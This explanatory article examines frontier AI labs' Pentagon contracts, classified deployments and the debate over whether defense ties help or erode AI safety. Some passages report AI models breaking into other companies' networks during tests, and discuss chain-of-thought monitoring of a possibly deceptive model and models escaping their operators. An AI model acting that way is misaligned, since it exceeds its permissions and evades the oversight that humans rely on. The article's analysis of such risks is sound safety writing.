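# Defense Work by Frontier AI Labs and Its Effects on AI Safety

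## What defense work by frontier labs consists of

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, whose lab is Google DeepMind. All four won contracts in July 2025 from the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Under these and later contracts, the labs supply models, adapt them to military networks, brief officials and send engineers to work alongside troops. Some of the resulting uses are routine, such as a chatbot that helps a clerk fill in travel forms, while others support combat. Fortune (2026) reported that AI helped the US military identify potential targets during the war with Iran in 2026.

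People who study AI disagree about whether this work makes the technology safer or more dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about whose computers a model runs on, who can see what users ask of it, and who can change it or switch it off.

### From the lab to the user

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until it gives good answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, even without the lab's permission.

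Soldiers and analysts can use a model only if its weights sit on servers their network can reach, and the Pentagon has rules about which servers may hold which data. It grades servers by "Impact Level". Level 5 (IL5) is the highest grade for unclassified data. It covers controlled unclassified information, which Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) defines as sensitive government information that still requires specific safeguards. Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Networks at Levels 6 and 7 are open only to people with a security clearance, which is permission to see secrets that the government grants after a background check. A lab engineer without a clearance therefore can't see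 how people use her company's model there.

The unclassified route is simpler. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for its more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors, with a government version of Google's Gemini as the first model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By then the site had more than 1.7 million users, according to Pentagon figures in the trade publication MeriTalk. Even on this route, deployment can take months. Work on a version of ChatGPT suitable for controlled information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected to release it by early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

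Most use of GenAI.mil is office work. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI lists policy summaries, procurement drafts and compliance checklists, and promises that the data stays in the government's environment and does not train its commercial models. Some units also build agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built one that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the team's leader, whose conference remarks MeriTalk reported in *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

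Accounts of how well these systems work don't fully agree. The Department of War reported hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its May 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Four months later, an official complained in Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* of being unable to build agents there and of needing four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude.

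The classified route involves more companies. A cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, runs data centers that the government has approved for secret data. Often there is also a software contractor between the lab and the user. The main example is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Military staffs use its Maven Smart System to plan operations, including strikes. Claude got onto classified networks as part of Maven, and until spring 2026 it was the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network, according to *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026).

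In a system like Maven, the model is a replaceable part. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a CBS television interview in October 2026 that the people who build applications choose which model they use (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with the software, without the AI picking the targets. These figures come from the software's seller, but they give an idea of the kind of work involved.

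The rules for access to these classified networks are still changing. On 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial suppliers get authorization, network access and accounts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

An "edge" deployment runs a model on a device in the field, such as a drone or vehicle, where it can work without a connection to the cloud. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so the Pentagon can run these open-weight models on its own servers with no further involvement from the developer. Sankar named one such family, Nvidia's Nemotron, among the models now in use. With both edge and open-weight deployments, the company that trained the model may see nothing of what users do with it.

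OpenAI's Pentagon contract also provides for company engineers who help officials install and use the system, according to *The Intercept*'s *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The engineers can deploy to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. These terms appear in a contract document dated 27 February 2026. *The Intercept*, a news site, sued for the labs' Pentagon contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and published its findings in September 2026.

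### The safeguards that come with a model

Labs train models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, by showing them examples and rewarding them for refusing. This training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse remains wherever the model runs, although further training can weaken it. Filters are separate programs, often small models called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Whoever operates the servers decides whether the filters run. Refusal training, filters, monitoring and the power to suspend use are together called the safety stack.

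A usage policy is a lab's written rules on what customers may do with its models. The lab can enforce these rules only as far as it can see what customers are doing. For military customers, the most important rules are the red lines, which are uses the lab says it will not allow. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. The Pentagon wants an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for any legal purpose.

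The published passages of OpenAI's February contract for classified work permit "all lawful purposes" and then add limits on weapons and surveillance, most of which rely on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also says that the model runs only in the cloud, that the company keeps full discretion over its safety stack, and that engineers and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can read only part of the contract. Anthropic insisted on explicit prohibitions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. That is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from them.

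Labs also make government variants, which are versions of a model trained or configured for officials, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. When a lab releases a model publicly, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the dangers it found and the safeguards it added. The system card is the most complete account of the model that most outsiders will get.

### Four things people mean by "safety"

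People in this debate use "safety" to refer to at least four different goals, and the same defense contract can serve one of them while damaging another.

To many AI researchers, safety means control. The people in charge can direct, correct and stop a model, and it does not act against their wishes. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Ties with the security agencies could improve control. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and has expertise in hacking, runs voluntary tests of advanced models under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such tests might catch a dangerous model before its release. If the agency kept the results secret, the public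 would know less about the model than after an open test, so accountability would fall even as control improved.

Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a model to do harm, whether they are criminals, foreign spies or officials who turn it on their own citizens. The Pentagon's knowledge of threats can help labs do this. The July 2025 contracts provide for briefings to the labs on "operational missions and threats", and a lab that knows how hostile services operate can write better filters against them. But the contracts also aim to refine the models for military problems, including cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A model that becomes better at attacking networks as a result is harder to contain if it ever escapes its operators, so work that helps prevent misuse could also weaken control over the model.

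Soldiers and engineers tend to use "safety" to mean reliability, or whether a system works as intended in the conditions where people will use it. The armed forces are stricter about this than the software industry. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. Labs that had to meet this standard would probably learn things about their models that office customers don't require them to find out, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon will hold them to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised the issue after the 2025 awards. She argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems. She pointed to Grok, which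 had just praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions, as a sign of what happens without such checks.

Making a model more reliable can conflict with preventing misuse. An officer who needs an answer may see a refusal as a malfunction, but training refusals away also removes a barrier for anyone who wants to abuse the model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court cited occasions on which Claude had supposedly refused the government's tasks when it upheld one of the findings against Anthropic in September 2026. The note adds that Anthropic had since resolved these refusals.

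The fourth goal is accountability to the public, meaning that voters, courts, legislators and journalists can find out what companies and the government do with the technology, and can object. Defense work helps with this because a lab's contract with the Pentagon is, in principle, open to a records request, while its contract with a bank is private. *The Intercept* obtained more than 400 pages through such a request, though the government had blacked out many passages, including the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. Accountability can also conflict with preventing misuse, because officials, who answer to voters in a way that a company's chief executive does not, may insist on a use that the lab would have blocked.

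### From bans to contracts

OpenAI and Google used to rule out much of this work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until the company deleted those words in 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to let its AI be used for certain kinds of surveillance or for technology whose main purpose is to injure people.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the government may pay under each contract, so the amount it has paid may be lower. According to the same announcement, Joint Staff officers and the military's regional commands would get general-purpose models in an Army workspace, and other users would get them inside existing data platforms such as Maven.

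The four awards were prototype agreements, under which a company builds and tests a working version of a product before the government commits to buying it in quantity. The prototypes had to meet a broad requirement to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". *The Intercept*'s documents show that the Pentagon was buying advice along with software. The labs agreed to brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, to join them in simulated crises, and to forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf objected to the forecasts in particular, because a company that reports on the dangers of what it sells has a conflict of interest. Later amendments added products whose descriptions the government redacted.

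Anthropic refused to sign an amendment of this kind, for use on classified networks, unless it included the company's prohibitions. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February 2026, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". Fortune reported that by early March the Pentagon had also brought in xAI and was still trying to get Google's models into classified settings.

On the morning of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later and published its own statement (Oracle, 2026), and the Pentagon's release now lists all eight. Reflection, the least familiar of them, is an Nvidia-backed startup that makes open-source AI. The list includes Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, rather than his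 AI company, xAI.

The announcement made the arrangements look more finished than they were. According to a Pentagon official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), some of the eight companies had active contracts, while others had agreements but no contracts yet. OpenAI's entry on the list was its existing February agreement. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying and, according to Breaking Defense, did not say when the models would be available. The common wording was that the government would use the technology for "lawful operational use".

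### Who supplies the Pentagon now

For months, Claude was the only model on the classified network. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes so often. The suppliers that have replaced Anthropic are makers of closed models, makers of open models, and cloud companies that mainly provide infrastructure.

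| Company | What it supplies | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | On GenAI.mil since December 2025; classified agreement of 1 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026; classified agreement of 27 February 2026; available in Maven |
| SpaceX | Grok, xAI's model | On GenAI.mil since 31 August 2026, under the supplier name Starshield AI; classified agreement of 1 May 2026; available in Maven |
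| Nvidia | Nemotron open-weight models | Classified agreement of 1 May 2026; in use, according to Sankar |
| Reflection | Open-source models | Classified agreement of 1 May 2026 |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Mainly cloud infrastructure | Classified agreements of 1 May 2026 |

Users seem to pick among the models by task. One defense official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for search and ChatGPT for text. Michael said that people using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

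Anthropic was once the sole supplier and is now excluded, at least on paper. In September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off its models and that the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. In October, Sankar said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Both men had reason to make the switch look easy, since Michael had been the Pentagon's public voice in the dispute and Palantir sells the platform on which the switch took place. The exclusion may also be incomplete. Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. In November, Anthropic was seeking a rehearing of the case it had lost on appeal, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration urged the court on the 18th to refuse.

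## The case that defense ties make AI safer

People who think defense work makes AI safer usually start by arguing that the labs are vulnerable, because they are private companies building something foreign governments want to steal. They argue that the state can give the labs protection, information and influence they would not otherwise have.

The argument has two versions. In the conditional version, ties to the Pentagon help as long as the lab keeps its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold this view, though they disagreed about which safeguards were enough. In the strong version, private companies should not control the most advanced AI at all, so the state should lead its development through a national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024.

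### The labs' conditional version

Anthropic offered Claude to the US government in stages, starting with two Claude 3 models for intelligence agencies. It let selected agencies use them for foreign intelligence analysis, such as finding covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action while diplomacy could still prevent it. Its bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the broader reason in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), where he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and refused only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

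OpenAI's reasoning is more about democratic government. In February, it said that the military needs strong models because its adversaries are adopting AI, and that OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. In July, it published principles adding that a democracy can govern AI only if its government has access to powerful models and understands them. The principles cover the same uses as the February red lines and also rule out uses that evade oversight. OpenAI may end a partnership with a government that persistently departs from them.

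But a lab has to know whether its conditions are being met. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited", and it relies partly on government overseers to fill the gap. If neither the lab nor the overseers can see how officials use a model, there is no way to tell whether the conditional version is succeeding or failing. If a lab discovered a serious breach and stayed anyway, that would be strong evidence against the conditional version.

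### 1. Only a state can protect model weights from another state

In *Situational Awareness* (IV. The Project), Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably can't protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. It would need help from US intelligence agencies, strict vetting of its staff and physical protection for its data centers. He argues that this security matters for safety because a careful developer may want to use its lead over rivals to slow down for a few months and make a model safe. If a rival state has already copied the weights, that lead is gone, and the outcome depends on how careful the rival is.

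The claim depends on a foreign state trying hard enough to defeat a company's defenses, the US government being able to defend better, and the government protecting labs *because* they do defense work. The last premise looks the weakest. A contract to put a chatbot on Pentagon servers does not by itself protect the lab's own data centers, and the government could protect a lab that sold it nothing.

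State protection also has limits. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project built from existing components could end up with Chinese sabotage tools deep in its data centers, and moving the supply chains to the US would take years. The case for state protection would be weaker if spies stole weights from systems the government guarded, or if labs without defense contracts kept spies out just as well.

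### 2. Cleared staff learn of threats that others cannot

Intelligence agencies could help a lab improve its filters by sharing what they know about hostile intelligence services, but they can share it only with people who have clearances. When Anthropic announced its 2025 Pentagon award, it said it would work with defense experts to anticipate and reduce hostile uses of AI.

Security clearances help only if the agencies know something the labs don't and share it, and the labs can act on it. A cleared researcher can't repeat a secret to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones training the filters, so the agency would have to approve a version she could pass on. Labs also find some threats through their own monitoring. Amodei says Anthropic shut down Chinese Communist Party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. If labs with cleared staff blocked new kinds of attack no sooner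 than labs without them, the clearances would be adding little.

### 3. Officials who use the models learn to oversee them

Officials who work with a model every day find out where it fails, and that should help the government write sensible rules. OpenAI makes this claim in one sentence of its July principles: "Democratic accountability requires democratic capacity."

However, the officials who use a model are mostly not those who oversee its use. An analyst may learn that a model invents sources, but that knowledge does little for accountability until it reaches an inspector general, a judge or a congressional committee. OpenAI seems to recognize this, since its principles call for engagement with overseers as well as agencies. In August it announced an initiative to give oversight bodies expertise and tools (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Overseers who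 learn about AI from a supplier also need enough independence to criticize it.

The claim also assumes that governments can't learn as much in other ways. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing, which required no military deployment. The claim would be weaker if such testers understood the models' dangers better than the agencies that use them, or if officials trusted the models more and checked them less the longer they used them.

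### 4. A lab in the room can shape use, and a worse lab replaces one that leaves

Sam Altman made both parts of this argument to OpenAI's staff shortly after the company signed its classified agreement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also predicted that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

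The argument that "someone worse will do it" is valid if four things are true:

- The Pentagon will get a comparable model from another company if this lab refuses.
- The other company is less careful.
- This lab's safeguards still work once the model is in military hands.
- This lab's decision doesn't change what the other companies do.

The first three arguments interact. Let *A* be the harm from military use when the careful lab is the supplier, *B* the harm when a careless rival is, and *N* the harm when the Pentagon has no frontier model. If a rival replaces the careful lab with probability *p*, the expected harm from refusing is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*N*. Supplying the model is better only if *A* is smaller than that.

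Suppose *N* is 0 and *B* is 10. If the careful lab's safeguards reduce the harm to 6, it should supply the model whenever the chance of replacement is above 60%. If they reduce it only to 9, the chance must be above 90%, so a lab with weak influence needs to be almost certain that someone would take its place. OpenAI would probably reject setting *N* to 0, because it thinks a military without strong AI leaves the country exposed. If *N* is larger than *A*, the careful lab should supply the model even if no rival would.

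Replacing a lab also takes time. On the day OpenAI reached its agreement, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms but that Grok was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. If OpenAI and Google had also refused, the Pentagon might have had to use a weaker model for some time. The later switch away from Claude doesn't show that xAI alone could have replaced Anthropic, because the Pentagon had several suppliers by then.

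The companies also watch one another, which makes the fourth condition doubtful. Each lab can cite the others as its reason for signing, so they can all end up signing even if each would have refused had the others refused. A shared stance had some support inside OpenAI, where many employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). One solution is a law that binds every supplier, so that a careless company can't win business by offering fewer limits. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

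The two halves of the argument are also in tension. A lab can shape how the Pentagon uses AI only if the Pentagon would lose something when the lab left, but the replacement argument assumes it would lose little. Both can be true within a narrow range, where a rival's model is good enough to use but bad enough that officials would rather accept the careful lab's safeguards than switch. Altman, who hopes to have the best models, is betting that his lab will stay in that range.

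The replacement may not be worse. OpenAI says its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's original one. If that is right, Anthropic's departure brought in at least one supplier that is more careful, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Amodei expected that another company might replace Anthropic and offered to help with the transition. He refused the Pentagon's terms on grounds of conscience, and comparing outcomes doesn't answer someone who thinks taking part would be wrong.

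The argument is strongest when the first lab can block specific uses and an equally capable but clearly less careful rival will sign a contract regardless of what the first lab does. It would be weaker if a lab's exit left important tasks undone, or if the labs that stayed never prevented a use that the Pentagon wanted. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether those labs have prevented any.

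### 5. Soldiers need reliable systems and will pay for reliability

A model that misidentifies a target can kill the wrong people, so the military has more reason than most customers to want models that work as intended. Amodei appealed to this interest in his dispute with the Pentagon, arguing that frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that supplying them for that purpose would endanger American troops and civilians.

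The claim assumes that military buyers can recognize unreliable systems before they fail in use, and will accept delay or extra cost to avoid them. It also assumes that the money improves the qualities safety researchers care about. A drone that reliably hits the target it is given is useful to a commander, but building it may teach a lab little about whether a much more capable model would obey its operators. Customers may also ask for something other than reliability. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists improvements based on customer feedback, including that the models refuse less when they handle classified material.

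One observation already counts against the claim. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. But this is one side's account of a bitter negotiation, and officials may have declined for reasons unrelated to reliability. A pattern of waived tests would be much stronger evidence.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

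Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published Situational Awareness, a book-length series of essays. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive within a few years, and that the US government would respond with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

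He did not think this required literal nationalization. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

He thinks security alone would justify such a project, but he gives two more reasons. The first is the chain of command. He thinks no chief executive should control what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that courts, elections and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. The second is competition, which pushes labs to take risks even when each would prefer to slow down, whereas a merged project could decide to wait for three months. He also thinks regulation would be too slow if AI improved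 very quickly, though it might work if progress were slower.

These reasons conflict with the conditional argument made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which depends on the supplier keeping its own safeguards and being able to walk away. In a national project, the government would hold both powers. Aschenbrenner also qualifies his claim. He calls it mainly a forecast, says that a government project is inevitable but may not be a good one, and isn't confident that it would be competent.

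By autumn 2026 the labs had become Pentagon suppliers, as in his Boeing comparison. But they had not merged and still competed with one another, so these contracts do not give them the power to slow down together that he expected from a project.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. The argument against ordinary regulation depends on AI advancing quickly. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects to his framing of AI as a matter of national security, which plays down the options of a pause and of cooperation with other countries. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, points out that the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for nuclear command as a model for keeping power out of one person's hands.

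Opinion about state control of AI does not follow the usual political lines. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes it as the latest of many attempts to put a powerful technology under central management in the name of safety. Ackerman, a journalist critical of the labs, supports nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he thinks "oligarchs" shouldn't own something so dangerous. Altman has said he has long thought it might be better for AGI to be a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

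### What a careful project would need

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it happened. She drew partly on semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with open discussion, with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed or who they were, so her proposals are best read as one researcher's informed design. She recommends seven features:

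1. **Information escalation.** Staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, with protected channels for emergencies and dissent.
2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and longer halts need more senior approval.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress gives a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to block the training or internal use of a new model.
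4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks the safety work, while another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** This office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises, including stolen weights and a coup from inside the project.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
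7. **A plan for automated research.** The project limits how much authority it gives to AI systems that do AI research, and how far they may speed it up.

Some of these proposals go well beyond existing practice. The board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities makes recommendations that the Department of Energy can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the geopolitics division kept apart from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Better access to secret intelligence can therefore make developers less careful if the intelligence is wrong.

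She agrees with Aschenbrenner that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful company would overtake it. But she warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present system does. She also concludes that following her rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to show that models much more powerful than today's are safe.

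That delay conflicts with the usual reason for wanting a project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. An administration that started a project to win a race would be under pressure to drop the pause rules whenever a rival seemed close. If it gave the safety board only an advisory role, or kept training after its own staff had called a halt, the strong version would lose its main claim to making AI safer.

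## The case that defense ties erode AI safety

Critics of defense work doubt that a lab's safeguards will last once the Pentagon is the customer. They describe a gradual decline:

1. Secrecy shuts out the people who would normally check a lab's claims about its models.
2. A powerful customer presses the lab to deliver quickly and to train models that refuse less.
3. Safeguards that the lab loosened for this customer become normal for others.
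4. The lab comes to depend on the customer and stops saying no.
5. The lab's safety team can't see how people use the model, so it has nothing specific to object to.

Few critics make all five claims. The AI Now Institute mainly objects that labs judge their own risks in private. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped *The Intercept* sue to obtain the Pentagon contracts, wants more openness. One of its members, Vivian Dong, told *The Intercept* that the public deserves to know how the military uses AI and "under what constraints". Alex Turner, who resigned as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) to weak contract terms and to uses that the lab can't check. Other writers in the AI safety field, who worry mainly about losing control of advanced models, see the contracts as a sign that labs drop their promises under pressure.

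Some of these claims can be true without the others. A safety team can't object to classified use it can't see, even if the lab barely needs the contract. But the claim that loosened safeguards spread can be true only if a lab has loosened some.

### Secrecy and self-assessed risk

Heidy Khlaaf, who was a systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, draws her argument from older branches of engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered the formal analysis of risk. Starr distinguished the engineers' job of estimating how much harm a technology may do from society's job of deciding how much harm to accept in return for the benefits. He thought that letting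 technical experts make that decision was a mark of an autocratic society.

Safety engineers express society's decision about acceptable risk as a number. On one common scale, a system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and a system at the loosest level may fail up to once in ten. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular setting.

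Khlaaf and Myers West criticize frontier labs for testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities and then claiming that it won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without stating what probability of one they would accept or who agreed to that probability. If the military then uses the model, corporate secrecy hides how the lab built it and classification hides what the military does with it. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker had already argued that a focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was drawing attention away from present military uses, such as surveillance and target selection.

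This criticism is strong for specific military tasks, because general tests don't show how often a model will mistranslate an intercepted phone call. The criticism is weaker when Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss catastrophic risks as speculative. Khlaaf has cited the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason to doubt that labs can design good safeguards. Those incidents are also evidence that models can escape the limits their makers set, which is the risk the labs say they are testing for.

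The claim about secrecy would be much weaker if assessors with security clearances, independent of both the lab and the commanders, tested classified systems and sometimes blocked one. The public would still be uninformed, but there would be an outside check.

### Speed, refusals and precedent

Khlaaf criticized the military's enthusiasm for speed in remarks to NBC News that the AI Now Institute reproduces, calling speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" given how inaccurate the models are.

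Critics also expect the Pentagon to press for fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a written request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

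Defense customers can have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, since an intelligence analyst has to read about bombs and massacres. Critics worry that the customer with the most dangerous uses will end up with the fewest restrictions. Their case would be weaker if the Pentagon postponed a deployment because a model had failed its tests, or if independent testers found that a government version refused clearly illegal requests as often as the public one.

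An exception for the military could also affect later contracts. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The danger, according to the researcher, is that labs will get used to handing over general-purpose AI with few limits, and will find it much harder to tighten the terms when models are more capable. Khlaaf and Myers West are more concerned about civilian life. They fear that low safety standards for military AI will spread to policing, energy and border control, because military standards can set precedents for civilian ones.

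Contract terms can also get stricter. After a backlash from staff and customers, Altman apologized for OpenAI's "sloppy and opportunistic" February deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The claim about precedent would look wrong if the terms of Pentagon contracts kept getting stricter, or if labs kept their commercial safeguards unchanged for years after loosening the military ones.

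### Dependence

The simplest version of this claim, that labs need the Pentagon's money, is weak. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The Pentagon was excluding the company at the time.

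The better version of the argument is that fear of government punishment can push labs to accept the government's terms. The same article reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, far more than the contract was worth. Turner says he warned Google's lawyers that if the designation of Anthropic stood, the government could threaten Google with the same treatment in every later negotiation. He also argued in a memo that Google was likely to give in, because it has many government contracts and is exposed to antitrust action. Senior managers told him the company wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal, but it signed one in April 2026.

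Courts can limit this kind of pressure. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law, but the designation that the appeals court upheld in September remains in force. The claim about dependence would be wrong if labs kept turning down military work without government retaliation. Google may have turned down such work at least once. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review.

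### What the safety team can't see

Turner's argument about blindness concerns the "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text doesn't fully reflect the model's reasons, but a model that planned to deceive people might reveal the plan there. Turner expects any credible argument for the safety of Google's models to rely heavily on monitoring this text, which requires trained people with access to it. Google's engineers can't see into a sealed military data center, and he doubts that the military will have trained its own staff to monitor the text. A deceptive model there would face weak oversight while being close to powerful officials and important infrastructure.

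Google told Bloomberg that its deal gives the Pentagon access through an API, a channel by which a customer's software sends requests to a model (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Turner says managers offered this as reassurance, since a lab can usually scan the requests that reach it through an API. He guesses that Google instead places servers inside the military's network, with no connection back to the company.

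A lab that can't see requests will also miss misuse by people. Google says it weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, but Turner replies that it can't weigh uses it never learns about. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

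OpenAI says a lab can still see how its models are used on classified networks. In statements published with its February agreement, it says its cloud-only setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it does not supply models with the "guardrails off." One confirmed case of lab staff noticing and stopping a forbidden use on a classified network would be strong evidence for OpenAI's position, as would a trained military team that monitored chains of thought and had the authority to shut a model down.

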